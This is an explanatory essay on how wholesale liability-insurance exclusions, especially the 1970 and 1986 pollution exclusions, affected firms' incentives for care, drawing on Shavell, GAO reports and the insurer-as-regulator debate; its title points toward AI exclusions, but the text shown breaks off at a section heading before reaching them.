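# How wholesale insurance exclusions changed risky industries, and what AI exclusions would do to alignment work

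## What does it mean for insurers to exclude a whole kind of risk?

A business with liability insurance pays a yearly premium, and in return the insurer pays its legal fees and any damages when it is sued for harming someone. In the United States, the usual product is a general liability policy, which covers most ordinary accidents, such as a customer slipping on a wet floor or a kitchen stove exploding because of a manufacturing defect.

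An exclusion is a clause that removes a named kind of loss from a policy that would otherwise cover it. Most exclusions are routine. A general liability policy excludes car accidents, for example, because car insurance covers them. Occasionally, most insurers stop covering a kind of risk at about the same time, and little replacement cover is available. This kind of wholesale withdrawal happened with pollution in the mid-1980s, and by mid-2026 insurers were asking state regulators for permission to use new standard clauses that exclude generative AI.

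### One policy and one claim

The city of Kirkland, Washington, buys a general liability policy for its neighbourhood associations. AmGUARD's *Common Policy Declarations* (2024) lists a premium of $4,136 for the year from June 1, 2024. The insurer will pay up to $1 million for any one accident and up to $3 million for the year, amounts known as the policy's limits.

Suppose a visitor to an association's picnic trips over a cable, breaks a hip and sues the association for $1.2 million. The insurer must hire and pay lawyers to defend the association, even if the case looks weak. In *Certain Underwriters at Lloyd's, London v. Superior Court*, Justice Mosk of the California Supreme Court explained that under the standard policy, the duty to defend concerns harm the plaintiff alleges, while the duty to pay concerns harm the plaintiff proves. The lawyers' fees don't count toward the policy's $1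 million limit. The insurer may also settle at its own discretion. If a jury awards the full $1.2 million, the insurer pays $1 million and the association pays the other $200,000.

An association that doesn't have $200,000 is judgment-proof for that last part of the bill, meaning it has too few assets to pay the damages it owes and so too little reason to avoid causing them. The opposite problem is moral hazard, where people take less care because someone else will pay for the loss. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that how much care drops depends mainly on the policy's limits, since more cover leaves the policyholder with less to lose.

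Insurers try to limit moral hazard partly through deductibles, the first part of each claim, which the business pays itself. PropertyCasualty360's *CGL Endorsements Listing and Brief Description* (2016) gives a range of $250 to $25,000. The insurer can pay the whole settlement to close the case and then bill the business for the deductible. If a business wants more cover than one insurer will sell, it buys the cover in layers. GAO's *Liability Insurance* (1986), a briefing by Congress's audit agency, gives the example of a company that needs $1 million of cover. It buys $700,000 from one insurer and $300,000 from a second, which pays only once the first policy is exhausted.

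If a former member instead sues because of asbestos in a hall that the association used, the association pays its own lawyers from the first day, even if it did nothing wrong and eventually wins. The Kirkland policy has a total asbestos exclusion, and under the standard wording the insurer has no duty to defend a suit to which the insurance does not apply. A Washington endorsement (an add-on page that changes a policy) also covers the case where the insurer starts a defence but warns in writing that the claim may fall outside the policy. If none of the claim turns out to be covered, the insurer can recover what it spent on the defence after the warning.

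### Why some policies never quite end

Until 1986 nearly all general liability policies were occurrence policies, according to GAO. An occurrence policy pays for harm that occurs during its term, whenever the claim is made. A claims-made policy pays only for claims made during its term. The difference matters greatly for injuries that develop slowly, because the claim may come years after the policy ends.

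Suppose a manufacturer sells a glue in 1986, and a customer breathes the vapour that year, suffers hidden damage, is diagnosed with cancer and sues in 2011. Under occurrence policies, the 1986 insurer owes the defence and the damages, 25 years after it set the price and perhaps long after its last dealings with the manufacturer. Under claims-made policies, the 2011 insurer pays instead, provided the manufacturer has renewed every year and kept its original start date for covered injuries. A claims-made insurer that hears of the first cancers in 1995 can also exclude the glue from its 1996 policy, whereas an occurrence insurer cannot exclude it from policies already sold.

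Under the 1986 rules, however, a claims-made insurer that dropped a product in this way had to offer the customer an unlimited period for reporting earlier injuries, at no more than twice the last premium. Customers who bought this extension regained something close to occurrence cover, up to a single fixed limit. GAO also gave the example of a business that has $1 million of cover each year from 1986 to 1990, is responsible for a $1 million injury in each of those years, and receives all five claims in 1990. An occurrence insurer would owe $5 million, and a claims-made insurer would owe $1 million.

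Claims that arrive years or decades after the harmful act are called long-tail claims. Asbestos is the standard example. Many claims from exposures in the 1940s surfaced only in the 1970s or later. Long exposure can increase what insurers owe, because some courts held that they could be liable under every policy in force between the first exposure and the illness. Fifteen years of exposure to a carcinogen could therefore involve fifteen annual policies.

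Adding an exclusion to a 1987 policy doesn't change the coverage under the 1986 policy. Old occurrence policies continue to cover old harm, while the business has to pay for new harm itself. After insurers withdraw from a whole kind of risk, an industry can spend decades insured for past harm but not for new harm.

The insurance industry tried in 1986 to replace occurrence cover with claims-made policies, but failed (Aylward 2023). Nineteen states then brought an antitrust suit against the industry, and the case reached the US Supreme Court in 1993. Aylward finds no serious effort since then to change the policy's basic structure. The exclusions did change from edition to edition, as insurers added ones for asbestos, pollution, silica and lead.

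### How one clause reaches a whole market

Insurers pass part of their risk to reinsurers, companies that insure insurers, which lets them sell more policies than their own capital would support. When reinsurers cut back, many insurers therefore lose capacity at once, without any agreement among them. In *Making Sense of the Liability Insurance Crisis*, a 1987 article, Abraham reports that European reinsurers reduced what they offered American insurers towards the end of 1984, and judges this a more likely trigger for the shortage that followed than the fall in interest rates.

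The other channel is standard policy wording. The Insurance Services Office (ISO) began in 1971 as a non-profit association of insurers that gathered statistics and drafted model policies, and it now belongs to the data company Verisk. Verisk's 2025 annual report, *Form 10-K*, describes standard policy language for 32 lines of insurance and about 2,000 regulatory filings a year, and lists all 100 of the largest American property and casualty insurers as clients. Many insurers use ISO's wording unaltered and add pages of their own. Even insurers that don't subscribe often use similar or identical language, according to Insurance Journal's *How Do You Know If It’s an ISO Policy Form?* (2024).

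Kirkland's neighbourhood clubs bought a policy from AmGUARD, while the City of Austin bought one for construction work from a different insurer (Liberty Mutual, *Commercial General Liability Declarations*, 2023). Both policies use the same core ISO form, CG 00 01 04 13 (the April 2013 edition), and both carry ISO pollution exclusions. For asbestos and lead, each insurer attached its own clause, with much the same result for the policyholder. Common wording therefore helps insurers withdraw from a risk faster, but they don't strictly need it.

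Most general liability policies run for a year, and at renewal the insurer can reprice and attach new pages. An exclusion that ISO drafts once, and that regulators let through, can thus reach a large part of the market within about twelve months of its approval. Several things slow it down:

- States may require insurers to file new forms or obtain approval for them. ISO's 1986 revision was ready for use on January 1, and by late September 39 states had approved both its occurrence and its claims-made versions. Five had accepted only the occurrence version, another five had not acted, and Hawaii had refused both. The date on which a form takes effect can fall a year or more after the edition date printed on it, according to Big I's *Is It ISO or Is It Memorex Insurance Company?*, a guide from the independent insurance agents' association.
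- Some policies run longer than a year. Austin's construction policy lasts from April 2023 to April 2029, so an exclusion drafted in 2025 would ordinarily have to wait until 2029.
- Specialty cover often departs from ISO's wording. *Debunking the Standardized Nature of Insurance Policies* (2022) lists marine, aviation and product liability for life science companies among the exceptions.
- No insurer has to use an optional exclusion. Adoption is also hard to observe: in September 1986 ISO itself had no data on how many policies used its new forms.

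### What an exclusion does that a price rise does not

An insurer that has grown nervous about solvent vapour at a metal-plating shop could double the premium, which would leave the shop with full cover at a painful price. It could cut the limit from $1 million to $250,000. The shop would then pay no more than before for a small vapour claim, but it would pay everything above the new limit for a large one. The insurer could also refuse to renew. The shop would lose its cover for slips and fires as well as vapour, but it would know this. Kirkland's policy requires the insurer to give 45 days' notice and a reason, which leaves some time to look elsewhere.

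With an exclusion, the shop keeps its policy and is still covered for slips and fires, but the insurer won't provide lawyers or pay anything for claims over vapour. The exclusion is easy to miss in a policy with forty attached pages. The shop's customers and landlord may miss it too, because they may ask only whether the shop has general liability insurance.

Insurers have a reasonable argument for excluding a whole kind of risk. Joe Lam, who helped draft ISO's AI clauses at Verisk, told Carrier Management that without exclusions underwriters "might just walk away from the risk", meaning they would refuse to cover the customer at all. GAO heard the same argument forty years earlier: an insurer that can exclude one product need not cancel all of a customer's coverage because of it. Buyers could also sometimes buy back excluded cover. The 1986 forms included endorsements that restored some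 pollution cover, for anyone who could find an insurer willing to sell them.

An exclusion often removes cover that nobody consciously sold. This "silent cover" exists only when a policy neither names nor excludes a risk, usually because the risk was unknown or trivial when the policy was written. The insurer has collected no premium for it, and the business may not know it is covered. Ending silent cover is a smaller step for an insurer than withdrawing a product it had priced and advertised, which helps explain why exclusions can spread so quickly.

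### Why insurers withdraw

Insurers can average out losses only if the losses don't all happen together. Suppose 10,000 plating shops each have a 1 in 100 chance per year of a $1 million claim. If the accidents are independent, the insurer can expect about 100 claims a year, and between 80 and 120 in roughly 19 years out of 20. A premium a little above $10,000 per shop is enough. Now suppose the claims have a single cause, such as a solvent all the shops use, so that in any year either every shop has a claim or none does. The average loss is still $100 million a year, but it comes as a $10 billion loss on average once a century. To sell the same policies, the insurer would need access to about $10 billion, while a year's premiums would bring in only a little over $100 million.

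The long tail is a separate difficulty. The seller of an occurrence policy has to price every claim that this year's conduct will ever produce, while a claims-made insurer has to estimate only next year's claims. Better science can make liability more likely without making it easier to price. Abraham points out that experts could sometimes identify the cause of a disease after the fact, well enough to support a finding of liability, without being able to forecast how many people would fall ill.

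The law can also change during the tail. Abraham's examples from the 1980s include courts that held manufacturers liable for failing to warn of dangers nobody could then have known about, and courts that awarded the cost of medical monitoring to people who had been exposed but were not ill. Judges also read policies more broadly than insurers said they had meant them. An insurer can redraft its policy after such a ruling, but that gives little protection if it expects the next court to disregard the new wording too. Abraham argues that insurers responded by adding a charge for unpredictability itself. He acknowledges that this cannot be proved, since the evidence would be what the people who set the rates were thinking. GAO's account of the industry's motives has a similar weakness, because it rests on interviews with twelve insurance and buyer organisations and GAO did not try to validate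 the effects they described.

The last reason is that the riskiest customers are the most likely to keep buying coverage. Suppose half the plating shops are careful, with expected losses of $2,000 a year, and half are careless, with expected losses of $10,000. An insurer that cannot tell them apart charges everyone the average, $6,000. Some careful shops decide to carry their own risk, which raises the average loss among those remaining, so the insurer raises the premium and more careful shops leave. Eventually the insurer sells only to the careless shops, at $10,000, if it still sells at all. Exclusions by other insurers can have a similar effect. Once most of them have excluded solvent vapour, an insurer that still covers it will attract the shops with the worst vapour problems, which gives it a strong reason to exclude vapour too.

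Businesses that leave the pool, or are shut out of it, sometimes set up their own insurer. A mutual insurer belongs to its policyholders, so the members of an industry share each other's losses. A captive insurer belongs to the business it insures. It can hold reserves and buy reinsurance, but unless it passes the risk on, the loss stays with the company that caused it.

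## Should losing insurance make a firm more careful or less?

A firm that loses its insurance has to pay for its own accidents, which gives it a reason to prevent them. But it also loses anything its insurer did to keep it safe, such as inspecting its plant or lowering its premium when it bought better equipment. If the firm can't afford to pay for an accident, the victims bear much of the cost, and the firm has less reason to be careful. Economists have worked out fairly precisely when each effect outweighs the others.

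### When a safety measure pays for the firm

Suppose a chemical plant has a 2% chance each year of a leak that would cause $100 million of damage to its neighbours. A containment system costing $0.6 million a year would cut the chance to 1%. On average, the damage would fall from $2 million a year to $1 million. The system would save society $1 million a year, which is more than it costs, so the plant ought to have it.

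The owner's own calculation depends on who would pay for the leak. Installing the system makes financial sense for the owner if

x < Δp × L

where x is the cost of the system, Δp is the fall in the yearly probability of a leak, and L is the loss the owner itself would bear. Assume that the owner must pay for any damage it causes, however careful it was (a rule called strict liability), that victims always sue, and that the owner cares only about its average costs.

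- An owner with $200 million and no insurance would pay the full $100 million. The system saves it 1% of that, $1 million a year, so it installs the system.
- An owner with $30 million and no insurance can lose only $30 million. The system saves it $0.3 million a year, which is less than the cost, so it does without.
- An owner with full insurance at a fixed premium bears none of the loss. The system saves it nothing, so it does without. The insurer expects this and charges $2 million a year, ignoring its own expenses.
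- An owner with full insurance, whose premium falls from $2 million to $1 million once the system is in place, saves $1 million and installs it.

The fixed premium is also a poor deal for the owner, who pays $2 million a year when the system and the lower premium would together cost $1.6 million. Both sides would gain if the insurer could check the owner's precautions, but some precautions are hard to check. In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), the Harvard economist Steven Shavell gives the example of a nuclear plant, where an insurer can verify a safety device at low cost but may be unable to tell how well the utility trains its operators.

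### Taking the cover away

If the insurer excludes leaks from the policy, the owner may become more or less careful, depending on how much they can pay and whether the old premium rewarded care.

| Owner's assets | Old premium | Yearly chance of a leak with cover | Yearly chance without cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 million | Fixed | 2% | 1% |
| $200 million | Fell with care | 1% | 1% |
| $30 million | Fixed | 2% | 2% |
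| $30 million | Fell with care | 1% | 2% |

The exclusion makes a rich owner safer if its insurer had ignored its precautions, and a poor owner more dangerous if its insurer had rewarded its precautions. The other two types of owner behave as before. In an industry made up equally of the two types that change, the average accident rate would stay at 1.5%, even though every owner had changed its behaviour.

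Unlike the policy in the example, most policies pay only up to a limit. An owner with $200 million, a fixed premium and a $25 million limit would still bear $75 million of the damage, so the system would be worth $0.75 million a year to the owner. Only a limit of $40 million or more would deter the owner from buying it. Losing a general liability policy with a $1 million limit would raise the system's value to this owner by just $10,000 a year, plus something for legal fees. An exclusion should therefore have little effect on how carefully a large company guards against large accidents, unless the company had bought high limits.

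Insurers that can't observe how careful a customer is sometimes limit cover so that the customer bears part of the loss. Shavell, in *On the Social Function and the Regulation of Liability Insurance* (2000), gives the example of a $1,000 precaution that cuts the chance of a $100,000 liability from 10% to 7%. Someone with full cover won't take it. Someone with $60,000 of cover will, because they would have to pay the other $40,000 themselves and the precaution saves them $1,200 on average. The insurer can then charge for a 7% risk, so the premium is $4,200, where full cover would have cost $10,000. The result is general, and Parra and Winter (2023), in their survey of the theory, *Optimal Insurance Contracts under Moral Hazard*, describe moral hazard as the reason insurers offer less than full coverage. If cover was already partial for this reason, losing it changes care less than the table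 suggests.

Silent cover should have the same effect as the fixed premium, since an insurer that hasn't noticed a risk can't charge less to customers who control it. Ending silent cover should therefore make rich firms somewhat more careful and leave poor firms about as careful as before, though the victims of poor firms would lose a source of compensation.

### Owners who cannot pay

The owner has only $30 million, so it couldn't pay for most of the damage. In Shavell's 1986 model of such "judgment-proof" firms, the less a firm owns, the less care it takes under strict liability, and below some level it takes none. In the example, the containment system pays for itself only if the uninsured owner has more than $60 million.

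The result is milder under negligence, where an injurer pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. Taking proper care then removes the liability, whereas under strict liability it only makes an accident less likely. If courts regard the containment system as reasonable care, installing it saves the uninsured owner 2% of its assets a year instead of 1%, and any owner with more than $30 million will install it. But courts sometimes misjudge who was careful, so even careful firms face some risk. Shavell uses this risk to explain why firms buy liability insurance under a negligence rule.

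Judgment-proof firms also have little reason to buy insurance. Without cover or the system, the $30 million owner loses $0.6 million a year on average. Full cover plus the system would cost it $1.6 million, and the extra $1 million would mostly protect the neighbours, who would otherwise go unpaid. In Shavell's model, an owner in this position buys no cover if it cares only about averages. A risk-averse owner may buy it, but only if its assets exceed a critical level. So a poor firm with ample cover probably has it because a law, lender or customer required it, or because it came bundled into a general policy.

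This matters for the bottom row of the table, where losing cover makes the firm more dangerous. That happens only if the firm is poor, has large cover anyway, and has an insurer that rewards care. A poor firm with a small policy is different. Suppose the $30 million owner has $50 million of cover at a fixed premium of $1 million. A leak would still bankrupt it. The cover weakens its incentive to take care only because paying the premium leaves it with $29 million to lose, an effect Shavell (2005) calls premium-related moral hazard in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*. Removing the cover raises the system's value to the owner from $0.29 million to $0.3 million a year, still far below its cost. But the neighbours would collect $30 million after a leak instead of $79 million.

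A firm too poor to pay in full for the harm it causes can still have reason to be careful. Shavell's 1986 article describes an electric utility worth $200 million that runs a nuclear plant capable of causing $1 billion of harm. If the law makes the utility buy a $1 billion policy, and the insurer can't see how often it inspects the plant or how well it trains its staff, it may spend less on both. Without the policy, it could lose its own $200 million, so it may choose to pay for both. Similarly, if the containment system costs only $0.2 million, the $30 million owner would install it without insurance but skip it with full cover at a fixed premium.

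Shavell's 2005 article compares two possible government responses, requiring liability insurance and requiring a minimum level of assets. Requiring insurance works better if insurers can observe how much care firms take. If they can't, it may work worse, because an asset requirement doesn't weaken the incentives of the firms that meet it. The article treats injurers as individuals with fixed assets, though Shavell acknowledges that firms can raise capital or shield assets from lawsuits. A firm that expects to go uninsured has more reason to shield its assets.

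### Care and the amount of risky activity

A firm can reduce accidents by being more careful or by doing less of the dangerous activity. Shavell's example is an oil company, which affects the risk of spills both by how carefully it ships oil and by how much it ships. Losing insurance can push a firm's level of care and its amount of activity in different directions.

Suppose the chemical plant earns $1.5 million a year before the cost of leaks. Even with the containment system, the system and the remaining expected damage together cost $1.6 million a year, so society would be better off if the plant closed. An owner with $200 million would close it, insured or not. The $30 million owner without insurance would keep it open, skip the system, expect to pay $0.6 million a year for leaks and keep $0.9 million. With full cover, that owner would pay $1.6 million or $2 million a year, depending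 on the type of premium, and so would close the plant. A premium can therefore discourage an activity that costs society more than it earns, even if the insurer knows nothing about the firm's precautions.

Insurers can usually measure activity more easily than care, since sales or shipments are simple to count. In a short version of their argument published by the Cato Institute, the law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue compare the premium to a Pigouvian tax, a charge equal to the harm an activity does to others. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, points to cyber insurance, where insurers have kept total claims under control by relying on rough indicators such as a customer's size and sector. Relying on these indicators doesn't reward any particular precaution, but it makes expansion more expensive.

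The effect of losing insurance on a firm's activity depends on why the firm had it. If the firm bought it by choice, losing the option can't make the business more attractive. In Shavell's 1986 model, some risk-averse owners leave, including some whose work was worth doing. If insurance was compulsory and the requirement lapses too, firms with few assets face lower costs and may expand. If the requirement remains but nobody will sell the insurance, firms without enough assets of their own have to stop, however careful they are.

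### Do insurers make their customers safer?

Everything so far treats the insurer's attention to care as given. How often insurers actually pay that attention is a matter of dispute.

Insurers have the opportunity to influence how careful firms are. By Shavell's count, they paid $61 billion of the roughly $65 billion in American liability payments in 1990. Baker and Swedloff's *Regulation by Liability Insurance* lists seven things liability insurers do that resemble regulation: pricing by risk, choosing customers, designing contracts, managing claims, advising on prevention, funding research and dealing with public regulators.

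*Outsourcing Regulation* (Ben-Shahar and Logue, 2012) makes the optimistic case that insurance can make firms more careful. Insurers compete on price, so one that finds a cheap way to prevent losses can require it and still undercut its rivals. In the chemical plant example, an insurer could charge $1.2 million for cover if the owner installs the $0.6 million system. The owner's yearly bill, including the system, falls from $2 million to $1.8 million, and the insurer keeps $0.2 million above its expected claims. Once the customer has paid the premium, the insurer also saves money on each covered loss it prevents.

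Ben-Shahar and Logue argue that insurers often know more about safety than their customers do. A factory manager knows which precautions the factory has taken, but may not know how much each one reduces the risk. They describe pollution insurance policies written for a single site, and discounts of up to 30% for firms that join private environmental schemes with stricter rules than the law requires. They also cite a study of fuel storage tanks, whose owners had fewer accidents after moving from government funds to private insurance.

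Ben-Shahar and Logue count exclusions among the insurer's regulatory tools. Specialist pollution policies generally exclude gradual leaks, which the customer is more likely to know about in advance. Shavell reaches a similar view from theory, arguing that a well-designed policy should exclude careless acts the customer could easily have avoided and cover those it couldn't fully control, such as an employee's lapse. Exclusions like these leave the customer responsible for what it can control. A wholesale exclusion of pollution would also remove cover for accidents that a careful firm might have, and the insurer would no longer have any reason to send an engineer.

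The sceptics include Kenneth Abraham, who wrote the 1987 account of the liability crisis, and Daniel Schwarcz. In Trout's summary, they object that insurers fail to control moral hazard, fail to coordinate with each other and underprice risks to win market share. Some insurers even help customers avoid liability by ticking boxes or hiding information. Trout concedes that after a breach, cyber insurers sometimes provide lawyers who stop outside investigators from sharing their findings with the customer, because a written report could become evidence of negligence. This may reduce the insurer's claims but make the next breach more likely. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) extends these doubts to AI.

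*The Dark Side of Insurance* offers a broader objection. It argues that each insurer gains in the short run when its own customers become safer, but that insurers as a group have a long-term interest in keeping risk up, since without risk nobody would buy insurance. This seems a weak explanation for how a single insurer treats a single factory, because an insurer that neglected a cheap precaution would lose the customer to a competitor. The argument has more force where insurers act together, for example in lobbying.

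The sceptics compare insured firms with what the same firms would do uninsured. Insurance weakens the customer's incentives, and much of what insurers do about safety only offsets this effect. The $200 million owner would install the containment system without insurance, so even the best possible insurer could only get it to do the same. Ben-Shahar and Logue's examples of insurers promoting safety don't by themselves show that customers are safer than they would have been uninsured. Both sides accept that insurance sometimes reduces harm overall, but they disagree about how often, and the answer probably varies by risk. Many of Ben-Shahar and Logue's best examples, such as car insurance and workers' compensation, involve frequent claims that soon show insurers which customers are careless. Insurers don't get this feedback from long-tail claims.

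### Trout's two questions

Trout tries to work out when insurance helps by asking whether firms take too little care without it and, if so, whether insurers can raise that care by more than the cover lowers it. He has a commercial interest in the answer because he works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, one of several start-ups selling AI insurance or helping insurers to price it. He says that he finished the research before joining and that the company did not fund it.

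Lack of money is only one reason firms take too little care. Trout also lists the hope of a government bailout, competition that rewards speed, and overconfidence. Suppose the managers of the $200 million plant wrongly believe that the yearly chance of a leak is 0.5% and that the system would halve it. They value the system at $0.25 million a year and don't install it. An insurer offering $1 million off the premium would persuade them to install it. If that insurer then excludes leaks, the discount disappears and even this rich owner becomes more dangerous, contrary to the table.

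Safety measures can also benefit people who don't pay for them. A fireproof house protects the houses next door, and its owner gets nothing for that. An insurer that covers most of the street benefits when any house on it protects the others, so it has more reason than any one homeowner to pay for fire prevention.

Trout expects insurers to help less where the likely victims are the firm's own customers, because customers who know about a danger will pay less for the product or buy another one. He expects insurers to help most with rare, very large accidents that hurt outsiders.

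The answer to his second question depends on the customer, the type of risk, the type of insurer and the structure of the market. A risk that changes quickly is harder to monitor. An insurer with many competitors may hesitate to pay for research that benefits them all, while a mutual that insures a whole industry can spread the cost.

Insurers find rare, very large accidents the hardest to price, so they are most likely to exclude them. An insurer that can't estimate a risk probably wasn't rewarding care very accurately before it withdrew. So wholesale exclusions may tend to fall where insurers already had little influence on safety. If so, losing their supervision would matter less than Ben-Shahar and Logue's examples suggest. But an insurer that inspects its customers well may still withdraw because its reinsurers have cut back. And once an insurer withdraws, it has no reason to get better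 at judging the risk.

### What the theory predicts

The history of past exclusions can test several of these claims.

- Care should change first for new activity, while claims over old waste keep arriving under the old occurrence policies. The number of lawsuits in the first few years therefore says little about safety.
- Firms with plenty of assets should become safer, especially if they had high limits and an insurer that never inspected them. If their limits were small compared with the possible damage, little should change.
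- Poor firms should become less safe if their insurers had inspected them or rewarded precautions. If their insurers had done neither, poor firms should take about as much care as before, or slightly more.
- Poor firms should keep up or expand risky work where nobody asks for proof of insurance. Where a regulator, lender or customer still asks for it, the work should stop or move to firms that can show enough assets.
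- More firms should put dangerous operations into companies that own very little.
- If insurers come back with policies priced for each site, the safety of small firms that buy them should improve compared with similar firms that stay uninsured.

An industry's average accident rate could miss all of this, since the rates of rich and poor firms may move in opposite directions. A useful test would separate firms by how much they could afford to pay and by what their insurers had been doing before withdrawing coverage.

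## What happened to polluting industries when insurers stopped covering pollution?

American insurers stopped covering pollution in two steps. In 1970 they excluded slow leaks from the general liability policy but still covered accidents such as burst tanks, and in 1986 they excluded nearly all pollution. Between those dates, Congress made companies liable for old waste dumps and began regulating active ones. Polluting industries therefore lost their insurance as their legal liabilities grew, which makes it hard to separate the effects of the exclusions from those of the new laws.

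### What each version of the policy covered

Until 1966 the standard policy covered harm "caused by accident" but did not define "accident". Many courts took it to mean a sudden event on an identifiable date, so they denied cover to a factory whose waste had seeped into the ground for years. Other courts counted the seepage as an accident because nobody had intended the harm. Customers also wanted broader cover. In 1966 insurers replaced "accident" with "occurrence", which they defined to include continuing exposure, as long as the policyholder neither expected nor intended the harm.

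At least some insurers widened the policy on purpose. *Defense Department Pursuit of Insurers for Superfund Cost Recovery* (Miller, 1992) quotes a Liberty Mutual official who told an industry conference that the new form extended cover most in waste disposal. Makers of insecticides, paint and chemicals, the official wrote, "need this protection and should legitimately expect to be able to buy it". According to PropertyCasualty360, others in the industry said at the time that the new wording would not cover pollution if the policyholder intended or should have expected the harm.

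Suppose a chemical plant has two solvent tanks. Solvent leaks through a pinhole in the pipe under one tank and reaches the neighbours' wells over eight years. The other tank bursts one afternoon and floods the farm next door. Under the 1966 wording, the insurer would pay for the damage from both, provided the plant's managers hadn't expected the harm.

In 1970 the insurance industry's rating body, a predecessor of ISO, issued a mandatory pollution endorsement, and its wording became part of the standard policy form in 1973. The endorsement excluded harm from the "discharge, dispersal, release or escape" of smoke, acids, chemicals, waste and other pollutants into land, air or water, unless the release was "sudden and accidental". Insurers understood this to mean that a plant was covered for a burst tank but not for a slow leak. Courts later split almost evenly over whether "sudden" meant quick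 or merely unexpected, so some companies were still covered for slow leaks.

Rapid spills were easier to get covered. Vandals broke into an oil storage site owned by Lansco, a New Jersey company, and opened the valves. The site lost 14,000 gallons of oil, some of which reached the Hackensack River. Lansco spent about $140,000 on the clean-up. Its insurer refused to pay, but a court held that the spill was sudden and accidental and that the policy covered it.

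In 1971 Governor Nelson Rockefeller of New York pushed legislation to ban pollution insurance. PLUS's *Claims Made Bites* (2025), an insurance broker's history of the exclusion, gives his reason: a company that could buy protection for a small yearly premium might go on polluting, but might stop if it risked paying the full penalty itself. This moral hazard argument addressed a real problem, because some courts had made insurers pay for waste that companies dumped deliberately, on the grounds that the companies hadn't meant to hurt anyone. But the argument assumes that the premium doesn't rise with the pollution and that the company could afford the penalty.

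### Superfund and the 1986 exclusion

The Comprehensive Environmental Response, Compensation, and Liability Act of 1980, usually known as Superfund, made the present owner of a contaminated site liable for cleanup costs, along with the owner at the time of the dumping, the companies that sent waste there and the hauliers who carried it. Their liability is strict, and it covers even waste dumped before 1980. It can also be joint and several, which means the government can collect the whole bill from any one of them if the harm can't readily be divided.

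A plating shop that legally sent a few drums of sludge to a landfill in 1965 could have to pay for the whole clean-up if the landfill was leaking twenty years later and the government could find no other customer with money. Insurers complained that they now had to worry about every other company that had used the same landfill as a policyholder. They also faced claims under occurrence policies that they had priced long before Congress passed the act.

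The minutes of an October 1984 ISO committee meeting record that the committee wanted a "total pollution exclusion". Insurers began attaching one to policies in early 1985, and it became part of the standard form in 1986. The clause, as quoted by the insurance reference publisher IRMI, excludes harm from the "actual, alleged or threatened discharge, dispersal, release or escape of pollutants", and defines a pollutant as "any solid, liquid, gaseous or thermal irritant or contaminant". It has no exception for sudden accidents, so policies no longer covered events such as a burst tank. Because it also excludes "alleged" discharges, insurers no longer had a duty to defend a company against an unfounded pollution claim.

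| Standard wording | Pinhole leak over eight years | Burst tank |
|---|---|---|
| 1966 | Covered | Covered |
| 1970 and 1973 | Excluded, though many courts disagreed | Covered |
| 1986 | Excluded | Excluded |

A case from Maine shows the difference for a rapid spill. A flood broke oil tank pipes at a mill owned by Guilford Industries, and the oil ran downstream. The state told the company that it would have to pay for the clean-up and any damage. Guilford had done no more to cause its spill than Lansco had, but in 1988 a federal judge held that the pollution exclusion was clear and that the insurer owed nothing.

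Insurers call this clause the "absolute" exclusion, though ISO has since restored some cover. In 1988 it restored cover for smoke and fumes from a fire that gets out of control, in 1996 for fuel and fluids that escape from mobile machinery, and in 1998 for fumes from materials that contractors bring into a building. None of these changes covers leaks from a chemical plant's tanks. *Insurance Coverage for Environmental Clean-up Costs under Comprehensive General Liability Policies* (Julian and Schlumberger, 1996) describes general liability policies without the absolute exclusion as rare after 1986.

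### The rise and collapse of separate pollution policies

During the 1970s some insurers developed a separate product for pollution, the environmental impairment liability policy. Few companies bought one until the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) wrote a financial responsibility rule under the Resource Conservation and Recovery Act of 1976. The rule required every site that treated, stored or disposed of hazardous waste to show that it could pay at least $1 million for a sudden accident and $2 million for all sudden accidents in a year. Landfills, waste ponds and similar land disposal sites also had to show that they could pay $3 million for a gradual leak and $6 million for all such leaks in a year.

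The owner could meet the rule by buying insurance or by showing enough assets to pass a financial test. EPA applied the rule for gradual leaks to large companies from January 1983, to medium-sized ones from January 1984 and to the rest from January 1985. So the smallest companies, which were least likely to pass the test, had to find cover last.

GAO's *Hazardous Waste* (1988) followed the market through a survey of land disposal sites. GAO wrote to 1,667 sites and received usable answers from 644 that had actually disposed of waste on land. The answers were anonymous, so GAO couldn't check them, but the trend is hard to mistake. These are the figures for policies that covered only gradual pollution:

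| Year | Insurers | Policies | Total yearly cover | Median yearly price per $1,000 of cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1982 | 7 | 14 | $232 million | $1.20 |
| 1983 | 19 | 54 | $896 million | $2.50 |
| 1984 | 19 | 76 | $1,394 million | $2.70 |
| 1985 | 16 | 54 | $766 million | $7.50 |
| 1986 | 12 | 17 | $212 million | $13.17 |

At these prices, the $6 million of cover that a landfill needed for gradual leaks would have cost about $7,200 in 1982 and about $79,000 in 1986. Twelve insurers remained in 1986, but eight of them had written only one policy each. One insurer wrote 20 gradual-pollution policies in 1985 and only one in 1986, and other insurers took on only four of the customers it dropped.

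Some of the remaining policies were insurance in name only, because the insured company still bore the whole loss. Under these "fronting" policies, the deductible equals the limit, so the insurer pays the victim and then collects the full amount from the policyholder, who usually has to provide a bank's letter of credit in advance. This arrangement satisfies the regulator and protects the neighbours. Eight companies with 27 sites told GAO that they had fronting policies.

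Reinsurers withdrew first, starting with a leading London pool that stopped accepting pollution risks in January 1984, and others followed over the next year. American insurers blamed Superfund and court rulings that made them pay for gradual leaks they thought they had excluded. GAO also found that claims and expenses exceeded premiums every year from 1980 to 1985, and that by 1984 the industry's investment income no longer made up the difference, so insurers dropped lines that looked speculative.

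GAO also doubted that Superfund justified leaving this market. Most of the problems came from abandoned dumps, while the new policies covered working sites under federal supervision. These policies were increasingly claims-made, and insurers could exclude old contamination. But GAO couldn't confirm its view, because only one of the insurance executives it interviewed could provide a record of pollution insurance losses.

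The claims that insurers had paid by then were small. The median payment was $5,000 among 200 pollution claims closed in 1985 that GAO examined. But more than 11,900 claims were still open, and these probably included the expensive ones. GAO's *Hazardous Waste* (1991) reports that nine insurers paid an average of about $44,000 on the 2,393 pollution claims they closed in 1989, roughly $105 million in all. Insurers had reason to fear a growing bill, even if much of it came from policies they had sold long before.

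### The one insurer that stayed

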